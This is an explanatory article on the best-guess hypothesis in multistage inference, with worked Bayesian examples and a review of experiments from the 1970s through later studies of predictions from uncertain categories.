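# The best-guess hypothesis: treating likely intermediate steps as certain in multistage inference

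## Multistage inference and the best-guess error

People often draw everyday conclusions from facts they are not certain of. For example, a traveller gets a message from a friend who thinks the baggage handlers are on strike, and the traveller wonders whether the evening flight will leave late. The message is relevant to the flight only as evidence of a strike, and the friend may be wrong. Psychologists call this multistage or cascaded inference, in which a person reasons from data (the message) to a hypothesis (a late flight) through one or more uncertain intermediate states (strike or no strike).

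According to the best-guess hypothesis, people making such an inference pick the most probable intermediate state, take it as true, and draw the next conclusion as though the other states were impossible. A traveller who thinks a strike is likely, for example, reasons as if there were certainly a strike. This is called the best-guess strategy. The psychologists Steiger and Gettys set out the idea in 1972, and Gettys, Kelly and Peterson followed it up with an experiment in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (1973). That paper also appears in *Judgment under uncertainty*, the anthology edited by Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky that made research on errors of judgment widely known.

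Interest in the subject came partly from professions where long inferences are routine. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, give the example of a physician who wants to use the condition of a patient's lungs to make a diagnosis but has to infer that condition from the sound of a thumped chest. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, consider an army intelligence officer who reads messages about enemy activity, infers from them how the enemy has arranged its striking force, infers from that arrangement whether certain warning signs are present, and only then estimates whether the enemy will attack, defend or withdraw. They point out that even a plain report involves a stage of inference, because an event and a report of the event are different things. Schum (1973), surveying a journal issue on the topic,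 describes each event as one link in an often long chain from what people can observe to the hypotheses they care about.

### The correct calculation

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the correct answer with which to compare the best-guess strategy. It uses conditional probabilities. A conditional probability, written P(H|D), is the probability of H given that D is true. To apply the theorem, one multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of seeing the data if that state held, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1.

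Suppose the handlers strike on 500 of 2,000 evenings like the traveller's. The friend sends a worried message on 70% of the strike evenings (350) and on 10% of the other 1,500 (150). The traveller therefore gets 500 messages, 350 of them on strike evenings, so the probability of a strike given the message is 350/500, or 0.7.

That settles the first stage. For the second, write B for the intermediate state, which may be B1 (strike), B2 (no strike) or, in other problems, any of a longer list of states that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The correct probability of the hypothesis is then

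P(H|D) = Σ P(H|B) P(B|D)

where the sign Σ means "add up over all the states B". In words: take the probability of the hypothesis under each intermediate state, weight it by the probability of that state given the data, and add the results. This is the full sum.

The formula assumes that the data bear on H only through B. Once the traveller knows whether there is a strike, the friend's message must not change the probability that the flight will be late. The assumption would fail if the friend tended to send such messages from the airport on foggy nights, since fog delays flights whether or not there is a strike. The traveller would then need the probability of a late flight given both the strike and the message, which is harder to estimate. Johnson and Halpin make the same assumption at every stage of their longer chains, where each set of states depends only on its immediate neighbour.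 People often adopt it because the problem becomes unmanageable without it, but whether it holds depends on the particular case and can't be settled by calculation.

### One example worked three ways

Suppose that the flight leaves late with probability 0.8 if there is a strike and 0.1 if there is not. The full sum is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59.

A traveller using the best-guess strategy notices that a strike is the likelier state, assumes it, and answers with P(H|B1), which is 0.80.

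A third answer is the single-path product, which is the product of the probabilities along the most likely path. A strike has probability 0.7, and the flight is late with probability 0.8 if there is a strike, so the answer is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

Counting evenings shows where the two wrong answers come from. Of the 500 evenings with a message, 350 have a strike, and the flight is late on 280 of these. The other 150 have no strike, and the flight is late on 15. That makes 295 late flights in 500, or 0.59. A traveller who uses the best-guess strategy treats all 500 evenings as strike evenings, and so ignores the chance that the friend was mistaken. A traveller who relies on the single-path product allows for the friend's mistakes but leaves out the 15 evenings when the flight is late without a strike.

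In this example the single-path product is only 0.03 too low, while the best guess is 0.21 too high, but that ranking depends on the numbers. If flights without a strike were late half the time, the full sum would be 0.71, and the product of 0.56 would be further off than the best guess. In general, the single-path product never exceeds the full sum, because leaving out paths can only lower a total. The product is the probability that there is a strike and the flight is late, so it is a mistake to read it as the probability that the flight is late for any reason.

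Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* contrasts logic, where one valid path from the axioms to a conclusion is enough, with probabilistic inference, where a person has to examine and combine every relevant path between the evidence and the hypothesis. This difference may help explain why both shortcuts feel natural, since stopping after finding one good route to a conclusion is sensible by the standards of proof.

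The gap between 0.59 and 0.80 can change what the traveller should do. Suppose moving to a later connection costs £70 and missing the connection would cost £100. Moving is worthwhile only if the probability of a late flight is above 0.7. At 0.59 the traveller should keep the booking, but a traveller who relied on the best guess of 0.80 would pay to change it. The gap would not matter if the traveller only needed to know whether the flight was more likely to be late than not, because both figures are above 0.5.

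That agreement can also fail, particularly when there are more than two states. Suppose that the likeliest of three states has probability 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, and that the hypothesis has probability 0.9 under the likeliest state and 0.1 under each of the others. The best-guess estimate is 0.9. The full sum is 0.36 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.42, so the hypothesis is more likely false than true. When there are many states, even the most probable one may be improbable, and a person who treats it as certain is then relying on an assumption that is probably wrong.

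### Longer chains

The error grows with the number of stages. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at the start. A witness reports the correct answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise reports the opposite. A colleague repeats the witness's report with the same reliability, and so on down a line of people. The listener hears only the last person.

With two links, the message that arrives is true if both people were right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or if both were wrong, since the second reversal undoes the first. The second case adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.68. With three links, the message is true if all three people were right (0.512) or if exactly two of them reversed it. Two reversals can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, so they add 0.096 and bring the total to about 0.61. A listener who follows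 the best-guess strategy assumes that every earlier speaker was right and treats only the last step as uncertain, so they answer 0.80 however long the line is.

| Links | Full sum | Best guess | Single-path product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

After ten links the listener has learned almost nothing, but someone using the best guess is still as confident as if they had spoken to the witness directly. A listener who instead took the single-path product, 0.11, as the probability of the fact would conclude that the message is probably false, although hearing it is very slight evidence that it is true. The product is only the probability that all ten people spoke correctly, and it leaves out the many ways in which an even number of reversals cancel.

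The diagnosticity of the evidence, or how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another, declines in the same way. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is. A "yes" heard directly from the witness is four times as probable if the true answer is yes as it is if the true answer is no. The ratio falls to about 2.1 through two links and about 1.6 through three. Johnson and Halpin work with this quantity, carrying the impact of the data from stage to stage and applying Bayes' theorem to the final hypotheses only at the end. They observe that data which look highly diagnostic at first may turn out to be much less so once the analyst has followed them through the chain.

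### When the shortcut lowers confidence, and when it does no harm

In the examples so far, the best guess has given too high a probability, but it can also give one that is too low. Suppose a forecast gives the traveller a 0.6 probability of rain and 0.4 of snow, and flights leave late with probability 0.6 in rain and 0.95 in snow. The probability of a delay is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.74. A traveller who treats rain as certain because it is more likely would answer 0.60, underestimating the chance of a delay.

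A short formula covers both cases. With two states, of which B1 is the likelier,

best guess − full sum = P(B2|D) × [P(H|B1) − P(H|B2)].

For the strike this gives 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21, and for the weather 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.95) = −0.14. The best-guess strategy overstates the probability of the hypothesis when the hypothesis is more probable under the likelier state than under the neglected one, and understates it when the hypothesis is more probable under the neglected state. In a symmetric problem like the line of witnesses, the likelier state always favours the likelier answer, so the strategy can only raise confidence. An experimenter who used only symmetric problems would see overconfidence every time, and might well mistake it for a general property of the strategy.

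In the weather example, the traveller is only 0.6 sure of rain, and rain makes a delay only 0.6 probable, yet the correct probability of a delay is 0.74. The probability of a hypothesis can be this high because several different states can lead to it. Johnson and Halpin remark that confidence in a conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weakest step leading to it. This is true of diagnosticity, because a chain never has a larger likelihood ratio than its weakest link, but it is not true of the probability of the hypothesis.

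The formula also shows that the shortcut is harmless in two cases. The first is when B1 is nearly certain. If the traveller has seen the picket line and the probability of a strike is 0.99, the full sum is 0.793, and the best guess of 0.80 is close enough for ordinary purposes. The second is when every state has the same implication for the hypothesis. If flights leave late just as often with a strike as without one, it makes no difference which state the traveller assumes. With more than two states, the neglected states can have different implications, as long as their weighted average matches the implication of the most likely state. People meet such cases often enough, and a habit of reasoning from the best guess would then save effort with little loss of accuracy.

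The best-guess strategy causes trouble when the states are close in probability but have very different implications. If the probability of a strike falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the delay figures stay the same, the full sum falls only from 0.457 to 0.443, but the best guess drops from 0.80 to 0.10 because a different state is now more likely. Between 0.51 and 0.99, the best guess stays at 0.80. Slovic and colleagues describe the strategy as insensitive to the unreliability of the data, which is exactly true over that range.

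### Naming the likeliest state

Reporting the most likely state is not itself a mistake. A physician with room for only one word about the lungs in a patient's notes is right to write the most probable finding. One can also ask for the most likely sequence of states. In the university course *Informatics 2D*, Lascarides teaches the Viterbi algorithm, a standard procedure for finding the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a series of observations. The algorithm correctly takes a maximum over earlier states for this purpose, whereas calculating the probability of the current state requires a sum over them.

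The error begins when a person uses their best guess as a premise and forgets how uncertain it was. In *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (2015), Johnson, Merchant and Keil describe this as holding beliefs in a "digital", true-or-false form. In their example, a furry animal seen from a distance is a rabbit with probability 0.7 and a skunk with probability 0.3. An observer asked what it is should say "a rabbit". If 80% of rabbits and 2% of skunks hop, an observer asked whether it will hop should say about 0.57, but someone reasoning from the rabbit alone will say 0.8. If the observer then learns that half of all skunks hop, the correct answer rises to 0.71, but someone reasoning from the rabbit alone has no reason to change their answer.

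## The experiments of the early 1970s

When Steiger and Gettys proposed the best-guess hypothesis, most psychologists who studied probability judgments thought people were too cautious with evidence. This view came from experiments with bags of poker chips. Phillips and Edwards (1966) filled one bag with 60 red and 40 blue chips and another with the colours reversed. They chose a bag at random, drew chips one at a time, replacing each before the next draw, and asked people which bag it was and how sure they were. If seven of ten chips are red, the mostly red bag is about five times as likely as the other. People became more confident in the right bag, but not by as much as Bayes' theorem requires. Psychologists call this conservatism, and Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978) report in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* that many later experiments found it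 too. In Wheeler's doctoral research, people revised their odds almost correctly after a single piece of evidence but became conservative when they had to combine several, which suggested that combining evidence was one cause of conservatism.

The US military paid for research of this kind because conservatism wastes information. If a set of reports makes people only as certain as a fifth of them would justify, the other four-fifths are wasted, and perhaps the money spent collecting them is too. The Army was also about to introduce computers that would bring its analysts far more reports, many of them unreliable. *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) explains that analysts who were short of time often threw doubtful reports away, and that the Army wanted to know whether they could use these reports instead.

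One proposal was that people would judge each report and a computer would combine the judgments. Johnson and Halpin tried this with intelligence officers, who read 50 messages about an enemy unit on manoeuvres. Officers with the computer's help picked out what the enemy actually did sooner than officers without it, and gave it a higher probability. However, the experimenters had supplied the probabilities for the intermediate stages themselves and warned that this might have biased the comparison. Most of the officers expected such a system to save time but not to make them more accurate.

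When the evidence was uncertain, researchers often found that people were more confident than it justified, the opposite of conservatism. Overconfidence may be the worse error for a military commander. Fischer and colleagues point out that wrongly concluding that an enemy had begun an attack could lead to a nuclear exchange.

### What an unreliable report is worth

Suppose an event has probability 0.9 if one hypothesis is true and 0.1 if the other is, so its likelihood ratio is 9. A commander doesn't see the event but hears of it from a source that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happened. Under the first hypothesis, the source reports the event with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Under the second, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The report has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8.

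That drop is much bigger than "80% reliable" suggests. If the second hypothesis is true, the event seldom happens, so most reports of it (0.18 out of 0.26) are false alarms. Even if an event would settle the question for certain, this source's report of it has a likelihood ratio of only 0.8/0.2 = 4.

A person might deal with reliability in two simpler ways. One, which Johnson calls the "as if" strategy, is to treat the report as fully reliable and so give it the event's own likelihood ratio. The other is to multiply that ratio by the source's reliability. The table compares both with the correct value, for events whose probabilities under the two hypotheses add up to 1.

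| Source is right | "As if" | Multiplying by reliability | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 9 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 19 | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 9 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 19 | 11.4 | 1.4 |

Multiplying by a reliability figure takes the same fraction off every report, whereas the correct calculation takes far more off the strong ones. Schum, DuCharme and DePitts (1971) showed people evidence in a tachistoscope, a device that flashes an image too briefly for anyone to be sure of it, so the unreliability came from the viewers' own eyesight. The viewers allowed for their mistakes, but not enough, and they overestimated most when the evidence was strongest. No one had given them a reliability figure to multiply by, so the error is less likely to come only from the way experimenters word their problems.

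The likelihood ratio of the event is not always enough to determine the likelihood ratio of a report. An event with probability 0.09 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the other also has a ratio of 9, but it is rare under both, so most reports of it from the 80% source are false alarms. A report then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The "as if" strategy and the best-guess strategy differ in this case. If the hypotheses are initially equally likely, the event has probably not happened even when the source reports it, and someone reasoning from the best guess would assume that it had not.

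Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out formulas for combining agreeing or conflicting reports of the same event from more than one source. Suppose two sources, each right 80% of the time and making their mistakes independently, both report the event from the first example. Their reports together have a likelihood ratio of 5.8. A commander who multiplied the two separate ratios of 2.8 would get about 8, which is too high because it counts the event twice. If one source reports the event and the other denies it, the commander learns nothing about the hypotheses because the reports cancel out.

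### Testing the best guess

Steiger and Gettys gave people unreliable data and asked only which of two hypotheses was more likely. According to Fischer and colleagues, the choices supported the best-guess hypothesis. A task like this can test the hypothesis only if it includes problems in which the best guess and the full sum favour different answers, as they can when there are three or more intermediate states. Because nobody has to express confidence as a number, a reluctance to give large numbers can't distort the results. However, a choice doesn't show how confident the person was. Someone who ignored the less likely states completely would usually choose the same hypothesis as someone who ignored them but then lowered their confidence a little.

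In the experiment by Gettys and colleagues, people drew inferences in several stages from data that could take more than two values. Fischer and colleagues, including Kelly, who had also worked on the experiment, report that the answers were again too extreme and that people fell into two groups. The best-guess strategy described the median answers of the larger group almost perfectly, while those of the smaller group were closer to Bayes' theorem. This result is the most direct support for the hypothesis from these years, but it also shows that not everyone used the strategy. In addition, a group's median can follow a rule closely even when many of its members do not.

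Fischer and colleagues mean something slightly different by "best guess". In their example, a commander thinks that an enemy who plans to attack will make preparations with probability 0.9, and an enemy who does not will do so with probability 0.1. The commander's sources detect 60% of real preparations and, when there are none, falsely report them 20% of the time. Before any report, attack and no attack are equally likely. A commander who takes a report of preparations as true gives odds of 9 to 1 on an attack. A commander who multiplies those odds by 0.6 gives 5.4 to 1. The correct odds are 2.33 to 1.

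Fischer and colleagues call the second method, which gives odds of 5.4 to 1, the best-guess strategy. On their account, the larger group ignored the less likely state but did not treat the likelier one as certain. Slovic and colleagues, citing the same experiment, see the strategy as insensitive to unreliability, which fits odds of 9 to 1 better. In both accounts people neglected the less likely state, but the accounts differ on whether people also made some allowance for being wrong. This affects how large an error to expect.

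### Identifying an army unit

Johnson and Halpin tested whether the error grows as a chain gets longer. They gave 18 enlisted men a booklet of 24 problems about an unidentified enemy division, which could be one of three types, all equally likely at the start. In some problems the evidence concerned the division itself. In others it concerned a battalion, so the soldier had to infer the division's type from the battalion's. In still others it concerned a company, which added another stage. The booklet gave the probabilities linking the types at each stage.

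The more stages there were, the more extreme the soldiers' estimates became relative to the correct ones. The soldiers responded to the strength of the evidence and of the links, but they underestimated how much the evidence weakens across the stages.

The best-guess strategy predicts this pattern, but so does any method that reduces confidence too little at each stage, and the study did not compare particular methods. Its results do count against the possibility that the soldiers answered with the single-path product, which would have made them too unsure of the leading type of division, and increasingly so as the path got longer.

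### Reports from known liars

Johnson's own study looked more closely at how people reach their answers. The participants were 22 enlisted men who had just trained as image interpreters. Each problem showed two urns of 100 balls. One held between 75 and 95 red balls and the rest blue, and the other had the colours reversed. The experimenter told the soldiers to imagine that a coin toss had decided which urn to use. An agent then reported the colours of five balls drawn from that urn, each replaced before the next draw. Agents could lie, and the booklet stated whether each told the truth 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100% of the time. The soldiers circled the likelier urn and wrote down the odds in its favour.

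The 60 problems covered every combination of four pairs of urns, five agents and three kinds of sample. In each sample, one colour outnumbered the other by one, three or five balls. Johnson left out one soldier, who had given odds below 1, and analysed the answers of the other 21.

Choosing the urn was easy, with only one wrong choice in 1,320 answers, made by a soldier who noted that the agent was lying. Estimating the odds was harder. Afterwards, 20 of the 21 soldiers said they had multiplied the odds for a single ball by the surplus of one colour over the other, then by the agent's reliability. Eight said they also lowered the result when they thought the agent was lying.

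This method contains two errors that shift the odds in opposite directions. Suppose each urn has 90 balls of its main colour and the agent reports four red balls and one blue, a surplus of three. If the agent always tells the truth, the correct odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, but the soldiers' method gives 9 × 3 = 27 to 1. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the correct odds fall to about 23 to 1 and the method gives 21.6 to 1, which is close only because the errors nearly cancel. At 60%, the correct odds are only 2.6 to 1, but the method gives 16.2 to 1.

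The soldiers' actual odds followed a similar pattern. They were mostly too low, and generally became too high only at the lowest reliability. Adding a stage of uncertainty had therefore offset people's existing conservatism rather than making them overconfident at every level of reliability.

Johnson then used correlations to measure how closely each soldier's odds matched three rules, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The average correlation was 0.31 for Bayes' theorem, 0.65 for the method the soldiers had described, which Johnson calls the simple multiplicative rule, and 0.80 for a "derived" multiplicative rule. The derived rule takes the odds a soldier gave for the same urns and sample when the agent was fully reliable, and multiplies them by the reliability of the agent in question.

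The derived rule had an advantage because it uses each soldier's own answers. A soldier who ignored reliability would also have matched it well, since reliability changes its predictions much less than the urns and samples do. The soldiers' odds fell with every step down in reliability, which is better evidence that most of them were not using the "as if" strategy. The rule's fit also varied widely around the average. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the answers of five soldiers and below 0.60 with those of six.

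Whether the soldiers were using the best-guess strategy depends on how it is defined. Johnson's introduction describes a version in which a person first judges the evidence as though it were certain and then "shades" the estimate to allow for unreliability. Multiplying by reliability seems to fit that description, yet Johnson later says that the multiplicative strategy is not a best guess. Johnson is right in the stricter sense, where a person treats the most likely state as certain, because the soldiers did allow for lies. But they only weakened the evidence for one urn, without considering that a lie would be evidence for the other. If the agent says "red" and is lying, the ball was blue, and a blue ball favors the other urn.

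The request for odds may have made the error look worse, because multiplying by an agent's reliability can distort odds much more than probabilities. With one ball from the same urns and an agent who is right 80% of the time, the correct probability is 0.74. Multiplying the odds of 9 to 1 by 0.8 gives 7.2 to 1, a probability of 0.88. Multiplying the probability instead gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is very close to correct.

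Some evidence of the habit comes from outside these problems. An earlier experiment found that people paid too much for unreliable information, and Johnson suggests that multiplying by reliability would explain this. Snapper and Fryback (1971) had also proposed a multiplicative rule after finding that people were too confident in reports from a source of known reliability, but they did not test how well the rule fitted.

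### One observation or several

Slovic and colleagues overstated the evidence when they wrote that laboratory studies of multistage inference had "consistently" found the reverse of conservatism, given Johnson's results and those of Youssef and Peterson (1973). Youssef and Peterson compared single-stage and multistage problems with the same correct odds. According to Fischer and colleagues, people's odds in both kinds of problem were too low when the correct odds were large and too high when the correct odds were small, but when the correct odds were the same, people were more confident in the multistage version. This is good evidence that an uncertain intermediate step raises confidence by itself, even where the final answer is still too cautious.

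Youssef and Peterson gave people several observations at a time, while most of the experiments that found overconfidence used only one. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the best-guess strategy may appeal less to people who have several observations to consider. Alternatively, people may have used the strategy just as often while their difficulty in combining evidence hid its effect.

All of these findings come from small groups doing artificial tasks. Johnson and Halpin tested 18 soldiers and Johnson tested 21, which is enough to show that a typical answer was wrong, but not to estimate how many people in general use each shortcut. The problems stated every probability, and Johnson's booklet included an instruction with every problem to pay close attention to the agent's reliability. An analyst reading a real message has no such figures and may not think about reliability at all, in which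 case the "as if" strategy could be much more common than it was among Johnson's soldiers. But an analyst who knows the subject may think of other explanations for a report that would not occur to someone looking at a picture of an urn. Johnson called for tests in more realistic settings. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* likewise objects that many conclusions about human error rest on abstract or badly posed problems, and describes research using concrete cases closer to those that courts decide.

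## Later experiments on predictions from uncertain beliefs

Two decades later, psychologists who study categories found the same error in people's guesses about objects they could not identify for certain. Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (2012), give the example of a passing car that is probably a Nissan but may be a Hyundai. Guessing its fuel consumption is a multistage inference in which the make is the intermediate state. In 1991 the psychologist John Anderson proposed that people use the full sum for such guesses. Murphy and Ross published their first tests of this idea in 1994.

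### The children's drawings

The experimenters showed people several sets of coloured shapes and said that a different child had drawn each set. In one display (with patterns representing colours), Federico had drawn seven squares, four striped and three black. Cyrus had drawn four, all black, and the other children had drawn none. The experimenters then mentioned a new square and asked which child had probably drawn it, how likely that was, and what pattern it had.

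Federico drew 7 of the 11 squares, so he is the likelier artist. Someone using the best-guess strategy looks only at his drawings and answers "striped". The full sum favours black, with a probability of

7/11 × 3/7 + 4/11 × 1 = 7/11, or about 0.64.

In the 1994 experiments, changing the less likely child's drawings did not affect people's predictions, but the experiments may have been too insensitive to detect an effect. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* (2010), therefore used displays like Federico's, in which a single answer indicates whether the person considered one child or both. People gave the combined answer, black, only 30% of the time. Of 47 participants, 22 consistently relied on one child and 7 consistently combined the two. Participants knew they might have the wrong child, since they put the chance that it was Federico at about 65%, which is almost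 exactly right. Ross and Murphy, in *Category-based predictions* (1996), had already found the same neglect with short stories, even when they stressed the uncertainty.

Some of the combined answers were probably accidents, because a person who miscounts Federico's squares can also say "black". To find out how many, Murphy and colleagues changed the less likely child's drawings so that they no longer supported the combined answer. People still gave that answer 12% of the time, compared with 35% in the ordinary displays. From this difference and similar results, Murphy and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of answers come from combining the categories. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (2014) uses a similar subtraction for a decision task and reports 25 to 40%. In 1973, Gettys and colleagues had also found a smaller group whose answers were close to correct.

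### Equally likely states

If people neglect a state because it is less likely, they should stop neglecting it when two states are equally likely. Murphy and colleagues tested this with a display in which Lindsey and Monique had each drawn seven uncoloured shapes. Hearts were the most common shape overall, but Lindsey had drawn more circles than hearts and Monique more triangles than hearts. The 16 participants picked the girl they thought had drawn a new uncoloured shape, and put the chance that she had drawn it at 50.5% on average. They then answered hearts, the best prediction from both girls' drawings combined, 48% of the time, almost the same as when one child was clearly more likely (47%). Otherwise they named the shape that the girl they had picked had drawn most. When one girl's drawings were above the other's on the page, 14 of the 16 favoured the girl on top.

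In another experiment, the question named a child, and the instructions warned that this was not a hint. When the question named the likelier child, 7% of predictions matched the less likely child's favourite shape, compared with 57% when it named the less likely child. Some questions named a child who had drawn nothing of the right kind. People gave that child a 2% chance on average, yet in 54% of these cases they predicted a shape typical of that child's drawings. Ten of the 20 participants always did this and eight never did.

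These people were reasoning from whichever state had their attention, rather than from their best guess. The best-guess strategy may be the most common case of this wider habit, because people usually ask first which state is most likely and then have that state in mind when they go on to the next question.

How a problem divides up the possibilities can also direct attention. Suppose Brazil has a 20% chance of winning the next World Cup, four European teams have 15% each, and the rest share the remaining 20%. Brazil is the most likely winner, but the winner will probably be European. Someone who starts by picking a team will expect the victory parade in South America, while someone who starts by picking a continent will expect it in Europe. Lagnado and Shanks (2003) taught people about a set of cases with a similar structure. Participants' first judgments about category membership shifted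 their later ratings of an outcome, although all the judgments concerned the same data.

### Snails and share prices

Johnson and colleagues, who gave the example of the rabbit and the skunk, tested whether people make the same error with explanations. Participants read about a lake that had lost its sculpin fish and crayfish. One species of snail could have caused both losses, or two other species could have caused one each. Most participants preferred the simpler, one-species explanation. Participants also read that bacteria "usually" or "occasionally" multiply in a lake with each kind of infestation, and estimated the probability that this lake had the bacteria.

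In the table, A is the likelier explanation and B the less likely one. The figures are average estimates in per cent.

| What participants did or were told | Bacteria occasional under both | Usual under A only | Usual under B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an explanation | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| Rated the probability of both | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| Read that A had a 65% chance and B 35% | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| Read all the probabilities as numbers | 34 | 65 | 48 |

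People who rated both explanations gave B an average probability of 34%. Making bacteria usual under A raised these people's estimates by about 10 points, so making bacteria usual under B should have raised the estimates by about 5. Instead, the estimates fell by 1 point.

The third row is less convincing than it looks. Changing A moved the estimates by only about 5 points, so even if people had used the full sum, changing B would have moved their estimates by only about 3, which is hard to detect with 91 people. Johnson and colleagues also compared each person's answers with what that person's other ratings implied, and again found that people gave B too little weight. This evidence was much stronger in the third experiment than in the second.

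Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) extended the work with eight studies in *Belief digitization*. They made one hypothesis more plausible than the other by making it simpler, making it fit the evidence better, or stating the probabilities outright. In each case, people acknowledged that the less plausible hypothesis might be true but ignored it when making predictions. Johnson and colleagues call this belief digitization.

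Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, found a clearer effect with share prices. Participants read that a foreign government had a 70% chance of raising public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it. If the US stock market was unlikely to go up either way, they predicted a rise of 0.3%. If it was likely to go up after an increase in spending, they predicted 3.6%. If it was likely to go up only after a cut, they predicted 0.4%, although their other answers implied about 1.75%. Participants also neglected the less likely event when asked for the probability of a rise. That result can't be explained by participants giving the single most likely price instead of an average, which might be a reasonable way to answer a question about a future price. Participants with more investing experience did no better, although the sample was drawn from the public and not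 from professional traders.

### Updating as if certain, or not at all

The intermediate state can also affect what people conclude about their sources. In *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021) told 225 people about two early-warning tests for cancer. In one version, a blood test had been right in 6 of 7 positive reports, and a scan in 4 of 7 negative ones. A new patient then got a positive blood test and a negative scan. Nobody yet knew which was right, and the participants had to say whether their estimate of each test's accuracy had changed.

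Both estimates should fall slightly. According to the researchers' model, the patient has a 61% chance of developing cancer. Counting the blood test's new report as 0.61 of a success changes its record from 6 out of 7 (86%) to 6.61 out of 8 (83%). The scan's report counts as 0.39 of a success, which changes its record from 4 out of 7 (57%) to 4.39 out of 8 (55%). Only six participants lowered both estimates. A third of participants raised their estimate for the test with the better record and lowered the other, as though they knew that the better test was right. Another third changed neither estimate.

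Both groups thought the better test had about a 75% chance of being right. Those who had raised its accuracy said they would need to be 76% sure on average before doing so, compared with 84% for those who had changed nothing. Dewitt and colleagues suggest that both groups saw the choice as all or nothing. If so, the best-guess strategy has a cautious counterpart, in which people who are not sure enough of the most likely state ignore the evidence altogether.

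### Counting squares instead

In *Noncategorical approaches to feature prediction with uncertain categories*, Papadopoulos, Hayes and Newell (2010) doubt that people use the categories at all in tasks like the children's drawings. They think people who hear about a new square look at all the squares on the page, whoever drew them, and pick the most common colour.

The researchers designed displays in which each method gave a different answer. Peter had drawn six squares and Chris four. Peter's favourite colour was aqua, so someone who considered only Peter's drawings would say "aqua". Anderson's formula gives purple, because it uses each child's colours across all shapes and assumes that a child's choice of shape is unrelated to the choice of colour. Half of the ten squares were red, so someone who considered all the squares, whoever drew them, would say "red". This last method matched 97%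 of predictions. In three more experiments, which included sets of viruses and lists of patients' symptoms, it matched between 85% and nearly 100%.

Counting squares is also a correct way to answer. In Federico and Cyrus's display, 7 of the 11 squares are black, which is exactly the probability that the full sum gave. A person who counts them gets the right answer without deciding who drew the new one, and so can't make the best-guess error. People who answered "black" may therefore not have combined the probabilities for the two children. Counting also casts doubt on some of the 1994 results, because in several of those experiments it led to the same prediction as relying on the most likely child.

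Murphy and colleagues replied by asking 20 people to choose among written justifications for an answer. Only 4 of the 40 choices were for counting squares regardless of which child drew them, while 18 were for relying on the most likely child and 14 were for combining information about the children. People may not know how they reach their answers, so the experiment with Lindsey and Monique is stronger evidence. Someone who ignored which child drew each shape would have no reason to predict circles after picking Lindsey and triangles after picking Monique. Neither side has explained why the results differ so much. The displays had different numbers of children and different mixtures of features, and one team tested Australian students while the other tested American students.

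*Speeded induction under uncertainty* (Newell, Paton and colleagues, 2010) supports the counting account. An earlier study had suggested that people combine categories when they have to answer quickly, but Newell and colleagues found that people in a hurry relied on which features occurred together, regardless of category. But counting requires a supply of similar cases. Papadopoulos and colleagues kept all the drawings in view and acknowledge that people who have to remember past cases may rely more on categories.

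Konovalova and Le Mens (2018), in *Feature inference with uncertain categorization*, obtained results that fit neither account. They argue that earlier experiments tested Anderson's model unfairly, because the model assumes that features are unrelated within each category, and in those experiments they were related. In their own experiments, people saw an animal's level of one hormone and predicted its level of another, without being told whether it was a mouse or a rat. Within each species, the two levels were unrelated. Anderson's model predicted people's answers better than either a model based on the most likely species or one that ignored species.

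Yet people based each prediction on one species instead of blending the two. In the Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky points out that they gave a level of either about 55, typical of one species, or about 75, typical of the other. The likelier a species was, the more often they gave its level, so they did not always choose the likeliest species, and both influenced the answers overall. Choosing one species was a reasonable way to answer this particular question, because a compromise of 65 would have been typical of neither.

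### What reduces the error

Murphy and colleagues found that people did much better if they first wrote down a probability for every child, not just the most likely one. This raised combined answers from 34% to 69%. Telling people the probabilities did not help. Participants who read that one child had a 67% chance of having drawn a figure and another had a 33% chance gave the combined answer 32% of the time, compared with 47% for those who followed the usual procedure. Each group had only 15 people, so this does not show that the information did harm, but a pilot study also found no benefit.

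Writing down the probabilities does not always work, however. Participants rated both explanations for the damaged lake in Johnson and colleagues' study, and both possible government decisions in Johnson and Hill's, but still ignored the less likely one. This may be because rating the chance of a snail infestation gives people no reason to think about bacteria, whereas to work out the chance that Cyrus drew the square, they have to look at his squares and will see that they are black.

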